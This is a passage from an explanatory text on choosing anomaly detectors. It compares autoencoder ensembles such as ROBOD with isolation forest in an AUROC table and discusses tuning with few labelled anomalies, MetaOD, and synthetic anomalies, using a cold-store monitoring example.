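- **Depth.** Shortcuts skip the middle layers, so one network also contains several shallower autoencoders that share its outer layers.
- **Width.** Several copies train together on shared weights, and a fixed mask switches off some units in each copy to make it narrower.

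ROBOD averages the reconstruction errors of all these autoencoders. If each network also trains on only a tenth of the data, this takes 2% to 10% of the time that separate training would. These are AUROCs for the version that uses all the data, which is contaminated:

| Normal data | Plain autoencoder, average over settings | ROBOD | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 8s | 0.833 | 0.878 | 0.705 |
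| Cars from CIFAR-10 | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.627 |
| Heart records (Cardio) | 0.871 | 0.935 | 0.941 |
| Thyroid records | 0.811 | 0.861 | 0.979 |

ROBOD usually improves on an autoencoder with arbitrary settings. But all its members use the reconstruction hypothesis, and where that hypothesis works poorly, averaging the members doesn't help. On the thyroid records, isolation forest is far better and has only two settings to choose.

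Škvára and colleagues found almost no benefit from ensembles, but they averaged only the five or ten best versions of a method. Their result is compatible with that of Ding and colleagues, who compared their ensembles with a typical version, because averaging protects against a bad choice of settings but adds little to a good one.

Neither team averaged scores from different definitions in these experiments. Such an ensemble could catch both faults in the cold store, but the scores would need a common scale, and a weak member could worsen the result, as it did on Niimi's bank data.

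### Choosing with known or invented anomalies

A few labelled anomalies can help tune a detector, but tuning with too few can give worse results than using the default settings with no anomalies. In Škvára and colleagues' comparison, this happened with the one-class support vector machine and, to a lesser extent, the variational autoencoder. Settings tuned on so few examples probably fit those particular anomalies and not others. The nearest-neighbour distance was less sensitive to the number of anomalies, which makes it a safer choice when labels are scarce.

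Another option is to use labels from earlier tasks. MetaOD finds past data sets that resemble the new one and selects a detector based on the results on them. According to Ding and colleagues, as of 2022 researchers had tested it only on older methods without neural networks. It also relies on similar data having similar anomalies, which the cold store example shows is not always true.

Synthetic anomalies require no labels. Ghafourian and colleagues tested an existing method that generates artificial images with a diffusion model and trains a classifier to separate them from normal images. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.984, and adding a centroid term raised this to 0.988. Both are far above the two-stage push-pull autoencoder's 0.717. However, the classifier started from a network already trained on ImageNet-21K, a huge collection of labelled photographs, so the synthetic anomalies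 explain only part of the improvement.

The disturbances in push-pull training are synthetic anomalies too. For the digits, Yamaç and colleagues cut out patches, rotated them and pasted them elsewhere in the image. Training the autoencoder to restore the original digit raised the AUROC from 0.947 to 0.985. Training it to also push its output away from the disturbed image raised the AUROC to 0.994. For CIFAR-10, they used changes such as shuffling patches and colour channels, but the AUROC rose by only 0.023 in total. This may be because the real anomalies were intact pictures of other objects, which don't resemble scrambled photographs.

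Users can also keep synthetic anomalies out of training and use them only to compare detectors. Which detector does best then depends on the anomalies they invent. For the cold store, reconstruction error will do best if an engineer simulates broken thermometers by changing one reading in each pair, while distance from the centre will do best if the engineer simulates a cooling failure by raising both. The engineer has to predict the likely faults, but that is often easier than choosing between formulas.
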